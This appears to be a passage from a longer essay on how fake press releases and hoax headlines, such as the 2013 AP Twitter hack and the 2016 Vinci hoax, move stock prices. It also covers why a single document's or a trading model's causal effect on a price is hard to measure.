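In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1% and recovered within minutes. In November 2016, a fake release claimed that the French construction company Vinci had found accounting irregularities and dismissed its finance director. Bloomberg published headlines based on it almost immediately. Vinci's shares fell by about 18% before the company's denial reversed most of the drop.

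These cases come close to an experiment. Prices fell within minutes of the text appearing and rose again after a denial, which is hard to explain if something else had caused the fall. The cases show that a few false sentences can move billions of dollars if people or programs believe the source.

Famous hoaxes can't tell us how much a typical press release moves prices, because hoaxers choose alarming claims and a hoax that fools nobody doesn't become famous. A hoax can also move a price only temporarily, while a true announcement reports an event that can have a lasting effect. If Ostrey had delayed its release by a week, the shares might have risen by the same amount a week later, because the company would still have been earning more. The release would then have determined only when the price moved, since the final price depended on the event itself.

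The Emulex case also shows how hard it is to attribute a price move to one document. The collapse the SEC described came after news services had repeated the fake release. Their stories copied the release, so it was necessary for the collapse, but a trader who sold at $60 may have read only a news service's headline. A record of the release alone would miss the copies through which much of the market apparently learned of it.

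Identifying one trading model's part in the fall is harder still, because prices reflect the combined effect of everyone's actions. Thousands of people and programs saw the false headlines at about the same time, and some sold because of what they read. Others, including programs that process no text, sold because the price was falling. Dealers who withdrew their offers to buy would have made the fall steeper without selling anything.

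Suppose a fund had been running a news-reading model when the hoax headlines about Vinci appeared. Its logs could show that the model received the headlines, that its forecast turned negative, and that it sold a second later. The engineer could rerun the model without the headlines and confirm that it would not have sold. That would be excellent evidence that the hoax changed the model's output and even caused the fund's trade. It wouldn't show that the trade moved the price, because other sellers would probably have driven the shares down just as far if the fund had stayed out. To estimate the fund's own effect, the engineer would need the size of its orders, the offers to buy in the market at that second, and some idea of how everyone else would have traded without the fund's orders.
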